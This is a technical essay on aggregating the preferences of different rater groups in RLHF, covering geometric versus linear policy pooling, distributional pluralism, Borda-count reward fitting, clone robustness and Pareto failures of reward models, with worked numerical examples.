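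That reply is less convincing when β is small. A split of 18 to 1 corresponds to a reward difference of 2.9β. At β = 0.1 this is 0.29, so a rater would choose the preferred wording only 57% of the time. Errors of that size in the two reward models would be enough to push C down, even if no rater cared about the wording. Almost everything a language model can say has many paraphrases, so the result depends partly on how consistently the groups' reward models score them.

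Scott Garrabrant's essays on what he calls geometric rationality offer a philosophical argument for multiplying, though they support the geometric pool less than the name suggests. He argues that people often do better to maximise a geometric average than an arithmetic one, and finds the same pattern in Kelly betting, where a gambler maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and in Nash bargaining, which maximises a product of gains. He also applies this to belief, where someone who maximises the geometric average of the probability assigned to the true world will keep probabilities that match their beliefs, rather than assign all their probability to the most likely world, as they would if they maximised the arithmetic average.

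Garrabrant values this approach mainly because it gives possibilities proportional representation and because nobody can change the outcome by splitting one possibility into several. The geometric pool lacks the second property, as the two wordings of C show. To combine several hypotheses, he chooses the distribution Q that maximises Π_i Π_y Q(y)^(w_i π_i(y)). Taking logarithms turns this into minimising Σ_i w_i KL(π_i ‖ Q), and the solution is the linear pool.

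Garrabrant's defence of randomness does help Korbak and colleagues. A person who maximises expected utility can never strictly prefer a lottery to all of its prizes, yet the outcome of bargaining is often a lottery. Garrabrant concludes that rationality does not require a utility function. If he is right, wanting a model to vary its answers need not be a mistake. He admits that the essays don't form a complete framework, and he leaves open where to set the zero point of each utility before multiplying.

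### Can every group gain?

Lee and colleagues, who measure an agent's welfare by the log-probability it gives an outcome, defend geometric pooling by its effect on the members of a group. An agent gains from joining a group if its expected welfare is higher under the group's distribution π than under its own:

Δ_i = Σ_y π(y) log π_i(y) − Σ_y π_i(y) log π_i(y).

With three or more outcomes, geometric pooling can provably make every member strictly better off. For any weights, there are distributions for which this happens, as long as no single member has all the weight. Geometric pooling can't do this with only two outcomes, and linear pooling can't do it with any number of outcomes.

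We can build an example from their proof. Two groups mostly want the same standard answer, D. Group 1 sometimes gives a variant, E, and group 2 sometimes gives another, F, but each group almost never gives the other's variant.

| | D | E | F | Group 1's average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.33 |
| Group 2 alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.20 |
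| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.56 |

Group 1 gains 0.13 under geometric pooling and loses 0.23 under linear pooling, and by symmetry so does group 2. Geometric pooling nearly eliminates both variants and gives their probability to D, which each group ranks first. Linear pooling still produces D 90% of the time, but each group must put up with the other's variant 5% of the time.

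The case of two outcomes is simple enough to check by hand. If group i gives the first outcome probability x_i and the pool gives it x, the gain works out to

Δ_i = (x − x_i) · log( x_i / (1 − x_i) ).

A group gains only if the pool gives its preferred outcome more probability than its own policy does. But the pool always lies between the two groups' policies. If both groups prefer the same outcome, the group with the stronger preference loses, and if they prefer different outcomes, both lose. With the earlier policies (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the pool is (0.75, 0.25). The first group loses 0.33, and the second neither gains nor loses because it is indifferent between the outcomes.

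The result for linear pooling follows from entropy. Lee and colleagues show that

Δ_i = H(π_i) − H(π) − KL(π ‖ π_i).

A mixture of different policies always has more entropy than its members do on average, and the divergence is never negative. The weighted average of the gains is therefore negative, so at least one group must lose. One explanation is that linear pooling acts as a random dictatorship, in which one group's policy, chosen at random, decides each time and can hurt the groups that want the opposite.

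These theorems show that a shared gain is possible, but not how often it occurs. Lee and colleagues also prove that some collections of agents can't all gain under any positive weights. In the running example, no policy lets both groups gain. With a uniform reference and β = 1, welfare equals reward minus a constant, and each group's own policy gives it an average reward of 4.07. For both to gain, their combined reward would have to exceed 8.14, but no response gives them more than 5.89 together. Lee and colleagues also show that a group can gain while one of its subgroups loses, even when the subgroups' policies pool back to the group's original policy and so leave the overall pool unchanged.

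A more serious problem is what they count as welfare. They choose log-probability because language models learn from text by maximising the log-probability of that text. But raters don't necessarily value what this training maximises. By the formula for the best policy,

log π_i(y) = log π_ref(y) + r_i(y)/β − log Z_i.

A group's welfare therefore includes the reference's log-probability, so even a group that gives every response the same reward would count as better off whenever the pool favours responses that are likely under the reference.

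By this measure, a group's own policy isn't even the best policy for that group. Group 1 in the table of D, E and F could raise its average welfare from −0.33 to −0.11 by always answering D, and the geometric pool helps it by moving its policy part of the way there. If group 1 instead values the total that training maximises, with the penalty included, its own policy is already the best possible, and any other policy π lowers that total by β·KL(π ‖ π_1). The same is true of every group, so none gains from pooling under this second measure. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the geometric pool raises group 1's average welfare by 0.13 but lowers its total by 0.08.

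The Bayesian argument and the welfare argument therefore rest on conflicting assumptions. Korbak and colleagues treat the variety in a policy as worth preserving. Lee and colleagues find shared gains because their measure of welfare gives variety no value, so each group benefits when the pool reduces variety.

A weaker welfare argument still holds after the change of measure. The geometric pool minimises the weighted average of the groups' losses, β·KL(π ‖ π_i), so no other policy can leave every group at least as well off and some group better off. The linear pool has no such guarantee. In the running example, groups 1 and 2 lose 0.58 and 1.50 under the geometric pool and 0.89 and 1.59 under the linear pool, so both would choose the geometric pool. This argument depends on adding up the groups' totals and doesn't consider how evenly the losses are shared. Maximising Nash welfare, a product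 of the groups' gains, would share them differently.

### The veto

In a geometric pool, any member can remove a response by giving it zero probability. Lee and colleagues see merit in this because it guarantees each member a veto over outcomes it detests, and they count the lack of such a veto among the linear pool's disadvantages.

Absolute bans are the clearest example of this veto power. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution multiplies the reference model's probability by 0 for responses containing a curse word and by 1 for the rest, so the allowed responses keep their relative probabilities. If several groups each set such a ban, the geometric pool enforces all of them, and a group with 1% of the weight can block a response as completely as a group with 99%. This may be what a developer wants from a safety rule, but when the pool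 combines the preferences of groups of people, enough bans could rule out every response.

Finite rewards give a weaker veto, whose strength we can calculate. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1. A group with 95% of the weight prefers A by a reward gap of 0.2, so its members would choose A in 55% of comparisons. A group with the other 5% prefers B by a reward gap of g.

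| Minority's gap g | Minority's choices of B over A | A in the geometric pool | A in the linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 47% | 84% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 11% | 84% |

The minority prevails once 5% of its gap exceeds 95% of the majority's, which here means a gap of more than 3.8. If the majority preferred A by 2 instead of 0.2, the minority would need a gap of more than 38. With finite rewards, a small group can block a response only when it cares far more than the majority does. How much the block lowers the response's probability depends on β. At β = 1, with the majority's gap at 0.2, A still has a 45% probability even when the minority's gap is 8.

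This looks like protection if A is a joke at the minority's expense, since the minority avoids an insult and the majority gives up only a little amusement. Under the linear pool, the model would tell the joke 84% of the time, however much it hurt. But suppose A is an accurate answer about evolution, B is an evasive one, and the minority objects to A on religious grounds. If the majority finds A only slightly more useful, the numbers are the same and the geometric pool gives the same result. It depends only on the weights, rewards and β, so it can't distinguish objections based on harm to the people objecting from disapproval of what others read.

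A developer could cap the rewards so that no group's gap exceeds 4. In the table, this would keep A at 47% even if the minority's true gap were 8. But a grave harm would then count no more than a strong dislike. Comparisons barely distinguish the two even without a cap, since the minority would choose B almost every time whether its gap were 4 or 8.

A small group can also promote a response as effectively as it can suppress one, because rewards enter the average symmetrically. It can therefore impose a strong preference on a nearly indifferent majority. If the 5% preferred A by 8 and the majority preferred B by 0.2, the geometric pool would produce A 89% of the time. With many possible responses, a group that scores one far above the rest gives nearly zero probability to all the others, which in effect vetoes them.

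## The case for mixing policies in proportion to the population

Under the linear pool, the 5% minority in the last example would raise the probability of its preferred response from 12% to only 16%, instead of 89%. A group's policy adds at most the group's weight to the probability of any response, however strong the group's preferences are. Supporters of proportional mixing want this limit because they think a model serving people who disagree should give each response as often as the population would.

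### Reproducing disagreement

Researchers call this goal distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with an opinion that 70% of a population holds, which the model should then generate 70% of the time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g).

Here P_M is the model's distribution over answers y to a question x, and P_H is the distribution among the people in g, a population the developer must specify. The goal differs from Overton pluralism, where the model lays out the range of defensible views, and from steerable pluralism, where it adopts a perspective on request. If the population agrees, the model should nearly always give the same answer.

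One practical argument for mixing comes from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), who give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The right choice may depend on whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, so a model that always names the more popular dish would help little.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that mixing policies in proportion to the population is fairer and more stable. Suppose just over half of the raters prefer one of two responses. RLHF without a penalty then always gives that response. Nash learning from human feedback does the same, because it looks for a maximal lottery, a distribution that no other beats in more than half of comparisons. If a few raters change their minds, the output of either method can flip completely, whereas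 a proportional mixture would barely change.

They turn this argument into two requirements. A policy should give each response a probability of at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of raters who rank it first, and a group should not be able to push its favourite's probability far above the group's share of raters by misreporting its preferences. Random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random and gives her favourite response, meets both requirements perfectly.

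### Keeping the minority, losing the compromise

The linear pool turns into random dictatorship as β goes to zero, because each group's policy then always gives the group's favourite:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Linear pool, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Geometric pool, β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Linear pool, β = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
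| Geometric pool, β approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear pool, β approaching 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

At β = 1, group 2's favourite has a probability of 33% under the linear pool and 15% under the geometric pool. Under the linear pool, halving β raises this to 38% but cuts the probability of the compromise response from 19% to 5%. The linear pool therefore protects a minority's own favourite, but not a response that everyone finds acceptable and nobody ranks first.

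Under the Plackett-Luce model, the linear pool at β = 1 also gives each response as often as raters would pick it from all three, because the reference is uniform. At β = 0.5, the pool gives C only 5% of the time, although 19% of raters would still pick it. Weighting the groups in proportion to their size therefore makes the responses match raters' choices only if β and the reference are also right.

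### The reward behind the linear pool

Averaging the groups' rewards leads to the geometric pool. A different single reward leads to the linear pool. Let Z_i be the constant that normalises group i's policy, so that π_i(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i. Then

π_lin(y) = Σ_i w_i π_ref(y) exp(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) = β log Σ_i w_i exp(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i.

The last expression for π_lin has the form of the best policy for the reward R, and it already sums to one. Training on R with the usual penalty therefore gives the linear pool. In the running example, with C's score set to zero for comparison, the two rewards are:

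| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.31 | −1.19 | 0 |
| R | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0 |

The largest exponential dominates the sum in R, so a response scores well if some group loves it, even if another hates it. A response scores well on the average reward only if all the groups find it acceptable.

As β goes to zero, R(y) approaches minus the smallest amount by which y falls short of any group's favourite. In this limit A and B both score 0 and C scores −1.44, so C's probability goes to zero. The weights still split the probability between A and B 60–40. Their contribution to R, β log w_i, vanishes, but training divides R by β, which restores log w_i.

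Dividing by Z_i stops a group from gaining weight by exaggerating its rewards. Suppose group 2 doubles all its rewards. Its share of the mixture stays at 40%, whereas without the division it would rise to 98%. B's probability rises only from 33% to 38%, but under the geometric pool it would roughly double.

R is hard to compute because each Z_i is a sum over every possible response and changes with the prompt. A developer can avoid the calculation by drawing a group at random and answering with that group's policy, but must then keep a policy for every group.

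### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues show that a single policy may fail to preserve minority preferences even if its reward model is good. By the odds formula, training multiplies the reference's odds by the odds that the reward implies. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea, so the reward favours coffee by 7 to 3, and that β = 1. If the reference already favours coffee by 9 to 1, the trained model will favour it by 21 to 1 and suggest tea less than 5% of the time. If the reference favours tea by 9 to 1, the trained model will suggest coffee only 21% of the time, although most raters prefer it.

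Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model almost never produces what a minority prefers. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models. The reference model's relative probability for one response over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was much more even. They suspect that length is the cause, because a response's probability tends to shrink exponentially as it gets longer. The reference model also distorts the result when other divergences replace KL.

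A small β can cause collapse even with an even-handed reference. At β = 0.1, training raises 7:3 odds to the tenth power, making them about 4,800:1.

Their remedy is preference matching, which makes the policy proportional to exp(r) and independent of the reference policy. To derive it, they asked what term, depending only on a response's probability, must be added to the reward. This condition gives a differential equation whose only solution, apart from terms that don't affect training, is −log π(y). Preference matching is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus with α = 1 and no KL penalty.

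The method produced unnatural text when applied directly. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is high when a model gives its own words low probabilities. Xiao and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible strings, most of them meaningless, and that the reward model doesn't reliably give the meaningless ones low enough scores. They therefore kept the entropy term for text that is reasonably probable under the reference model and used the KL penalty for the rest.

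This change reduced the mismatch between the trained model's probabilities and the reward model's on pairs of responses from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the outputs did not become more varied. OPT-1.3B's entropy was lower than after ordinary RLHF in every setting tested, and its responses were more than twice as long.

Both the method and this test use one reward model as the target, not the shares of any groups. These targets agree when there are two responses, because a reward fitted to a 60–40 split implies 60–40, but they can differ when there are three. If a developer fits one Bradley-Terry reward to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair in the running example, preference matching gives (0.37, 0.23, 0.39). C comes first, although only 19% of raters would choose it from the three. If the developer instead averages the groups' rewards, preference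 matching gives the geometric pool, (0.36, 0.15, 0.49), because the example's reference is uniform and β is 1. In both cases, preference matching removes the reference's bias but does not represent the groups in proportion. Xiao and colleagues leave using several reward models to future work.

### What comparisons reveal about shares

To mix policies in proportion, a developer needs to know the proportions, which comparisons don't always reveal. Suppose the raters in the running example always answer according to a fixed ranking. Then 60% rank the responses A, C, B and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B, A beats C and C beats B, each by 60–40. A quite different population would give the same results:

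| Ranking | Original population | Alternative population |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 60% | 20% |
| A, B, C | 0% | 40% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 40% |

In the original population, 40% of raters want B most, while in the alternative population nobody wants B most and 40% want C most. No rule that uses only the comparisons can give both populations what random dictatorship would give them.

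Kim, Zhang and colleagues instead use upper bounds on the share of raters who rank each response first. If a response wins only 40% of comparisons against some rival, at most 40% of raters can rank it first. Their rule makes each response's probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any rival. Here the bounds are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the policy is (0.43, 0.29, 0.29), a compromise between the two populations. With only two responses, the bounds are exact, so the policy is exactly proportional to the population. But with M responses, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is a tenth of its share when there are 20 responses.

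In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the rule gave the worst-served group 49% of its proportional share on average, and the film it recommended beat a randomly chosen one in 60% of comparisons. RLHF's recommendation won 78%, but at least one group's favourite had no chance of being recommended. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because a rule that always picks the response that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, when there is one, can't guarantee the remaining groups any share.

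The evidence from language models is weaker, and comes from two experiments that didn't involve real people who disagreed. In the first, Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned on questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated raters. The worst-served group got 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing with DPO, but the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. The second used a larger dataset, with GPT-4.1 supplying comparisons for groups with different tastes in style. The worst-served group got 50% of its share, compared with 38% with DPO, with almost no drop in win rate.

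### Reward models that vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also do without labelled groups but learn several reward models. Each model has a weighted vote, which goes to whichever of two responses it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of votes for a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer fine-tunes one policy on each reward model and can then sample a policy with probability proportional to its weight, so the output distribution is a linear pool of the policies.

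Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. Suppose we draw k annotators at random from a population in which a share p prefers a response. The share of those k who prefer it has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So 25 reward functions, one per annotator, are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, however large the population is. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also show that good calibration on a large enough sample carries over to new comparisons, and that a larger ensemble needs more data.

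The training method first fits a reward model to the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, not to the majority verdict. It then fits each additional model to the remaining error and readjusts the weights. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models built on Llama-3-8B predicted vote shares better than any single model that always votes one way or the other. The gains levelled off at around six models. The comparison is lenient because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split if one reads its output as a probability. One of the datasets also used scores from other models in place of human annotators.

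An ensemble calibrated on pairwise comparisons won't necessarily produce each response as often as people rank it first. An ensemble whose members had the same preferences as the alternative population in the table would match the original population's comparisons perfectly, but at a small β it would give C 40% of the time and never give B. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would take richer feedback, such as asking raters to choose the best of several responses.

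### When the draw serves the wrong person

Even with the right shares, a random draw can give a user a response that most people reject. In the running example, B loses to A in 60% of comparisons and to C in 65%, yet the linear pool returns B a third of the time. As β goes to zero, members of group 1 get their favourite 60% of the time and members of group 2 get theirs 40% of the time. Across all users, that is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, compared with 60% if the model always answered A.

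Both groups would also get a higher average reward if the model always answered with the compromise, C. Each would get 2.94, compared with 2.63 and 1.75 under the 60–40 lottery. Kim, Zhang and colleagues list random dictatorship as Pareto efficient, but their condition only applies when everyone prefers one single response to another. It doesn't apply to C, because group 1 prefers A to C and group 2 prefers B to C.

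A defender of mixing can answer that always giving A would leave group 2 with nothing, despite the higher overall figure. The advantage of C also depends on how strongly the groups feel, which random dictatorship is designed to ignore. In their later survey, Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic criticism that rules rewarding broad acceptability favour bland compromises over distinctive responses that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Variety matters most in creative work, where Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues consider sampling especially valuable.

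They also suggest deleting reward functions that disagree with the population far more often than the best possible function does. They prove that functions whose disagreement rate exceeds m times the best function's, plus a margin, carry at most 1/(m − 1) of the weight in a well-calibrated ensemble, so deleting them does limited damage. With m = 11, that is at most a tenth of the weight. But the guarantee is useful only where people mostly agree. In one of their datasets the average majority was 63%, so even the best function would disagree with annotators at least 37% of the time, and no function could have a disagreement rate eleven times that high.

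A more direct answer is to let users choose a policy. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) propose a small portfolio that contains a nearly optimal policy for every possible weighting of a given set of rewards. This is feasible because a policy's score changes only gradually with the weights, so a policy that is best for one weighting is nearly best for similar ones. Their algorithm, PALM, lays a grid over the possible weightings, trains a new policy only where the existing ones might fall short, and then removes redundant policies.

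In the running example with a tiny β, three policies are enough. Always answering A is best when group 1's weight is above 67%, always answering B when it is below 33%, and always answering C in between. If each user picks her own policy, the population still gets A 60% of the time and B 40%, but every user gets her favourite.

PALM's worst-case guarantee is loose. With error parameters of 0.1 and 0.01, it allows about 560 policies for two rewards and about 230,000 for three. Kim, Moondra and colleagues report that, in practice, PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the best achievable scores than same-size portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weights.

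A portfolio ignores how common each weighting is in the population, since it covers weightings nobody holds as carefully as common ones. It also can't help when many people have to share one answer, as with a public notice, or when users don't say what they want. In those cases the developer still has to choose between drawing a policy at random and using a compromise.

### Questions with right answers

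Proportional mixing makes little sense for factual questions. If a tenth of raters believe a false claim, a proportional policy would misinform users a tenth of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. For highly contested issues, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues often prefer that a model answer neutrally or refuse rather than sample opinions at all, though they warn that neutral wording can hide a bias and that frequent refusals make a model less useful.

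These restrictions are sensible, but someone has to decide which questions they cover. In the earlier example about evolution, the majority would call the question factual, while the religious minority might call it a matter of conviction. Proportional mixing can't settle this disagreement, because it applies only once the developer has decided that the question is open.

Dangerous requests are a harder case for random draws. If a policy with 1% of the weight gives harmful instructions, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of receiving them at least once. No group has a veto under the linear pool, so the developer has to impose the same safety rules on every policy before the draw.

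### Who counts as a group

Developers who use group policies have to define the groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes an existing method that simulates communities, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, with separate language models and weights each model by its community's share of the population. The method assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) argues that using one model per group treats everyone in the group as alike, although people with the same demographic profile can differ in education and in the media they follow. It proposes generating answers from several perspectives in each group, then combining them first within groups and then across groups.

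How a developer divides raters into groups matters even if every reward is accurate. In the running example, the policy gives B 15% of the time if the developer averages all the raters' rewards as one group, and 33% if the developer separates the two groups and mixes their policies. The same choice arises within each group, because a policy trained on a group's average reward is already a geometric pool of its members' policies. That pooling can suppress a subgroup's unusual favourite before the linear pool is applied.

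Treating every rater as a separate group would remove the boundaries, but few raters judge enough pairs to train their own reward model. Pairwise calibration also avoids drawing boundaries, but it leaves the shares of favourites uncertain. Surveys can measure those shares directly when the possible answers are known in advance, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* relies on data of this kind, which gives the distribution of people's values for each question. Open-ended prompts have no fixed list of answers, so a developer has to estimate the shares from the raters' comparisons.

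## The case for counting comparisons

Comparisons show how often one response beats another, though they may not reveal which response each rater likes best. Some pooling rules use only these frequencies. They need no group labels or estimates of how strongly raters feel, and each rater has one vote per comparison. Standard RLHF, which fits one reward model to everyone's labels, is one such rule. Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward model and looks for a policy whose responses raters prefer to those of any other policy.

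In the running example, with 60% of raters in group 1 and 40% in group 2, the responses win these shares of their comparisons:

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 59.8% | 50.5% | 0.551 |
| B | 40.2% | | 35.3% | 0.378 |
| C | 49.5% | 64.7% | | 0.571 |

Each option's Borda score is the average of its row. A beats each of its rivals, but C has a higher average because it does better against B than A does. The rules in this section differ mainly in which of these facts they give more weight.

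### One reward model for everyone

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that RLHF's usual reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, whatever the raters' preferences are. The proof is short. Suppose raters compare all pairs equally often, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share who prefer y to z. If every response can have its own score, fitting the Bradley-Terry model means choosing the scores r that minimise

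L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_{z≠y} P(y ≻ z) log σ( r(y) − r(z) ),

where σ is the logistic function. The derivative of this loss with respect to r(y) is

Σ_{z≠y} [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y ≻ z) ].

At the minimum, the gradient of the loss is zero, so each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda score. If we also compare y with itself and count that as a tie, its predicted and actual win totals both increase by ½. The predicted total is then Σ_z σ( r(y) − r(z) ) over all candidates z, which is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. So a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

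The result still holds with the usual penalty on large rewards, which adds another increasing term. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

For the running example, the fitted rewards are close together:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the groups' rewards, with C at 0 | −0.31 | −1.19 | 0 |
| One reward fitted to everyone's labels | −0.05 | −0.53 | 0 |
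| Policy from the averaged rewards, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Policy from the fitted reward, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Policy from the averaged rewards, β = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Policy from the fitted reward, β = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

C's predicted win rates are 51.3% against A and 62.8% against B, which average 57.1%, as the theorem requires. But three scores can match the average win rates without matching the rate for every pair, and here both individual predictions are off. C is predicted to win most of its comparisons with A, but A actually wins 50.5% of them.

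The rewards are close together because disagreement and indifference can produce the same pooled labels. Nearly everyone in the example strongly prefers one of A and B, but they disagree about which, so the pooled labels look like those of a population that slightly prefers A. At a small β, the resulting policy is much less concentrated than the geometric pool.

### What the Borda score rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another interpretation of the score, as a response's average percentile across raters. Each rater's percentile for a response is based on how she values it relative to all the other candidates. A response can't score above the 100th percentile, however much someone needs it.

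Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out slightly improves the answers for most users but may leave poorer students unable to afford college. An average of the users' rewards would favour mentioning the grant, while the Borda score favours leaving it out. The researchers also recognise the opposite danger, that a rule that gives extreme preferences their full weight may cater to whoever has the most extreme ones.

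The Borda score does partly reflect the strength of preferences, though. If raters in the running example always followed their own rankings, A would come first with a score of 0.6, followed by C with 0.5 and B with 0.4. C comes first in the table because raters sometimes choose against their ranking, and do so more often when the gap is small. Members of group 1 pick C, the compromise, over A 19% of the time, while members of group 2 pick A over C only 5% of the time.

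Raters can also gain by misreporting. Members of group 1 want A to come first. They like B least and truthfully choose it over C in 5% of comparisons. If they chose it in 12%, C's score would fall below A's, and A would come first.

Pooling labels causes similar problems when the conflict is between objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on all the labels.

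Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The spread shows where the labels conflict, even if nobody recorded which instruction each rater followed. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of this distribution cut the rate to 13% and lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons only from 68% to 66%.

### Taking the majority's verdict first

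If a developer keeps only the majority's answer for each pair, the theorem still applies, but P(y ≻ z) is 1 if most raters prefer y and 0 otherwise. The Borda score becomes the share of rivals that a response beats by majority, and ranking by that share is the Copeland rule. In the running example, A beats two rivals, C beats one and B beats none, so A comes first.

With these labels, A wins every comparison, so raising its reward always lowers the loss and the fit has no finite solution. The size of the gap between A and C then depends on the penalty on large rewards or on when training stops, not on the raters. A 50.5% majority can therefore produce as large a gap as unanimous agreement.

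This result assumes that the majority label reflects the whole population. With panels of three raters drawn at random for each pair, the label for A and C is almost random, and C still comes first, with 0.60 to A's 0.58. A overtakes C only when each panel has more than about fifty raters. A small panel therefore produces a rule between Borda and Copeland, and the developer's choice of panel size determines which of the two it is closer to.

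### Near-duplicate responses

C's lead in Borda score depends on how often raters see B. If B makes up less than about 9% of the candidates, A overtakes C. Suppose the model that generates the candidates produces six wordings of A, six of C and one of B, and that raters value all wordings of the same answer equally. Each wording of A then scores 0.511 and each wording of C scores 0.510, so A comes first even though nobody's preferences have changed. Paraphrases affect the geometric pool only when the groups' rewards differ between wordings of the same answer.

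Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness even when the added response is only a near-copy. They propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. In one illustration, the space is a square with candidates at three corners, and one of these candidates has a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-copy beside it, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other candidates' weights barely change. In the running example, the six wordings of A would share roughly the weight that A had alone, and C would lead again.

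Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art did once the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed roughly the same. The test shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers say it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

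The weights also depend on a measure of distance between texts. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close by this measure but opposite in meaning. The developer has to decide what counts as similar, but no longer has to search for duplicates.

### Preferences that everyone shares

If every rater prefers y to y′, then y does at least as well as y′ against any third response and wins their direct comparison, so y has the higher Borda score. A reward model that can assign any score to each response therefore always scores y above y′ when raters unanimously prefer y.

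Real reward models can't score each response freely, because they have to generalise to text that nobody has rated. A common simplification is to describe each response by a list of numerical features and make the reward a weighted sum of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that such a model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen with the Bradley-Terry loss and with a wide class of other convex losses.

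Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that has only one rater. Here is a version with numbers. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and the rater cares about warmth twice as much as detail:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Rater's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
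| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The rater always prefers c to b, but the fitted reward model ranks b above c. The model's weights can take any values whose squares sum to one, and the best fit to her three comparisons puts a weight of almost 1 on detail and 0.004 on warmth. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from b and c almost entirely in detail, so weight on detail greatly improves the fit. Responses b and c are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

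This example depends on the limit on the weights, because larger weights could fit all three comparisons. Disagreement among raters imposes a similar limit by itself. If some raters prefer y and others prefer z, the loss grows when the model scores one much higher than the other, whichever it favors. This keeps the weights small, so the model has to trade off how well it fits the different pairs on which everyone agrees.

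Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. In their polynomial example, the raters split into two groups, of two thirds and one third, that agree about only one pair of responses. The example needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for polynomials of degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

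These are existence proofs with carefully placed responses, so they don't show how often trained reward models make this mistake. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because one response can easily be better than another on all of them.

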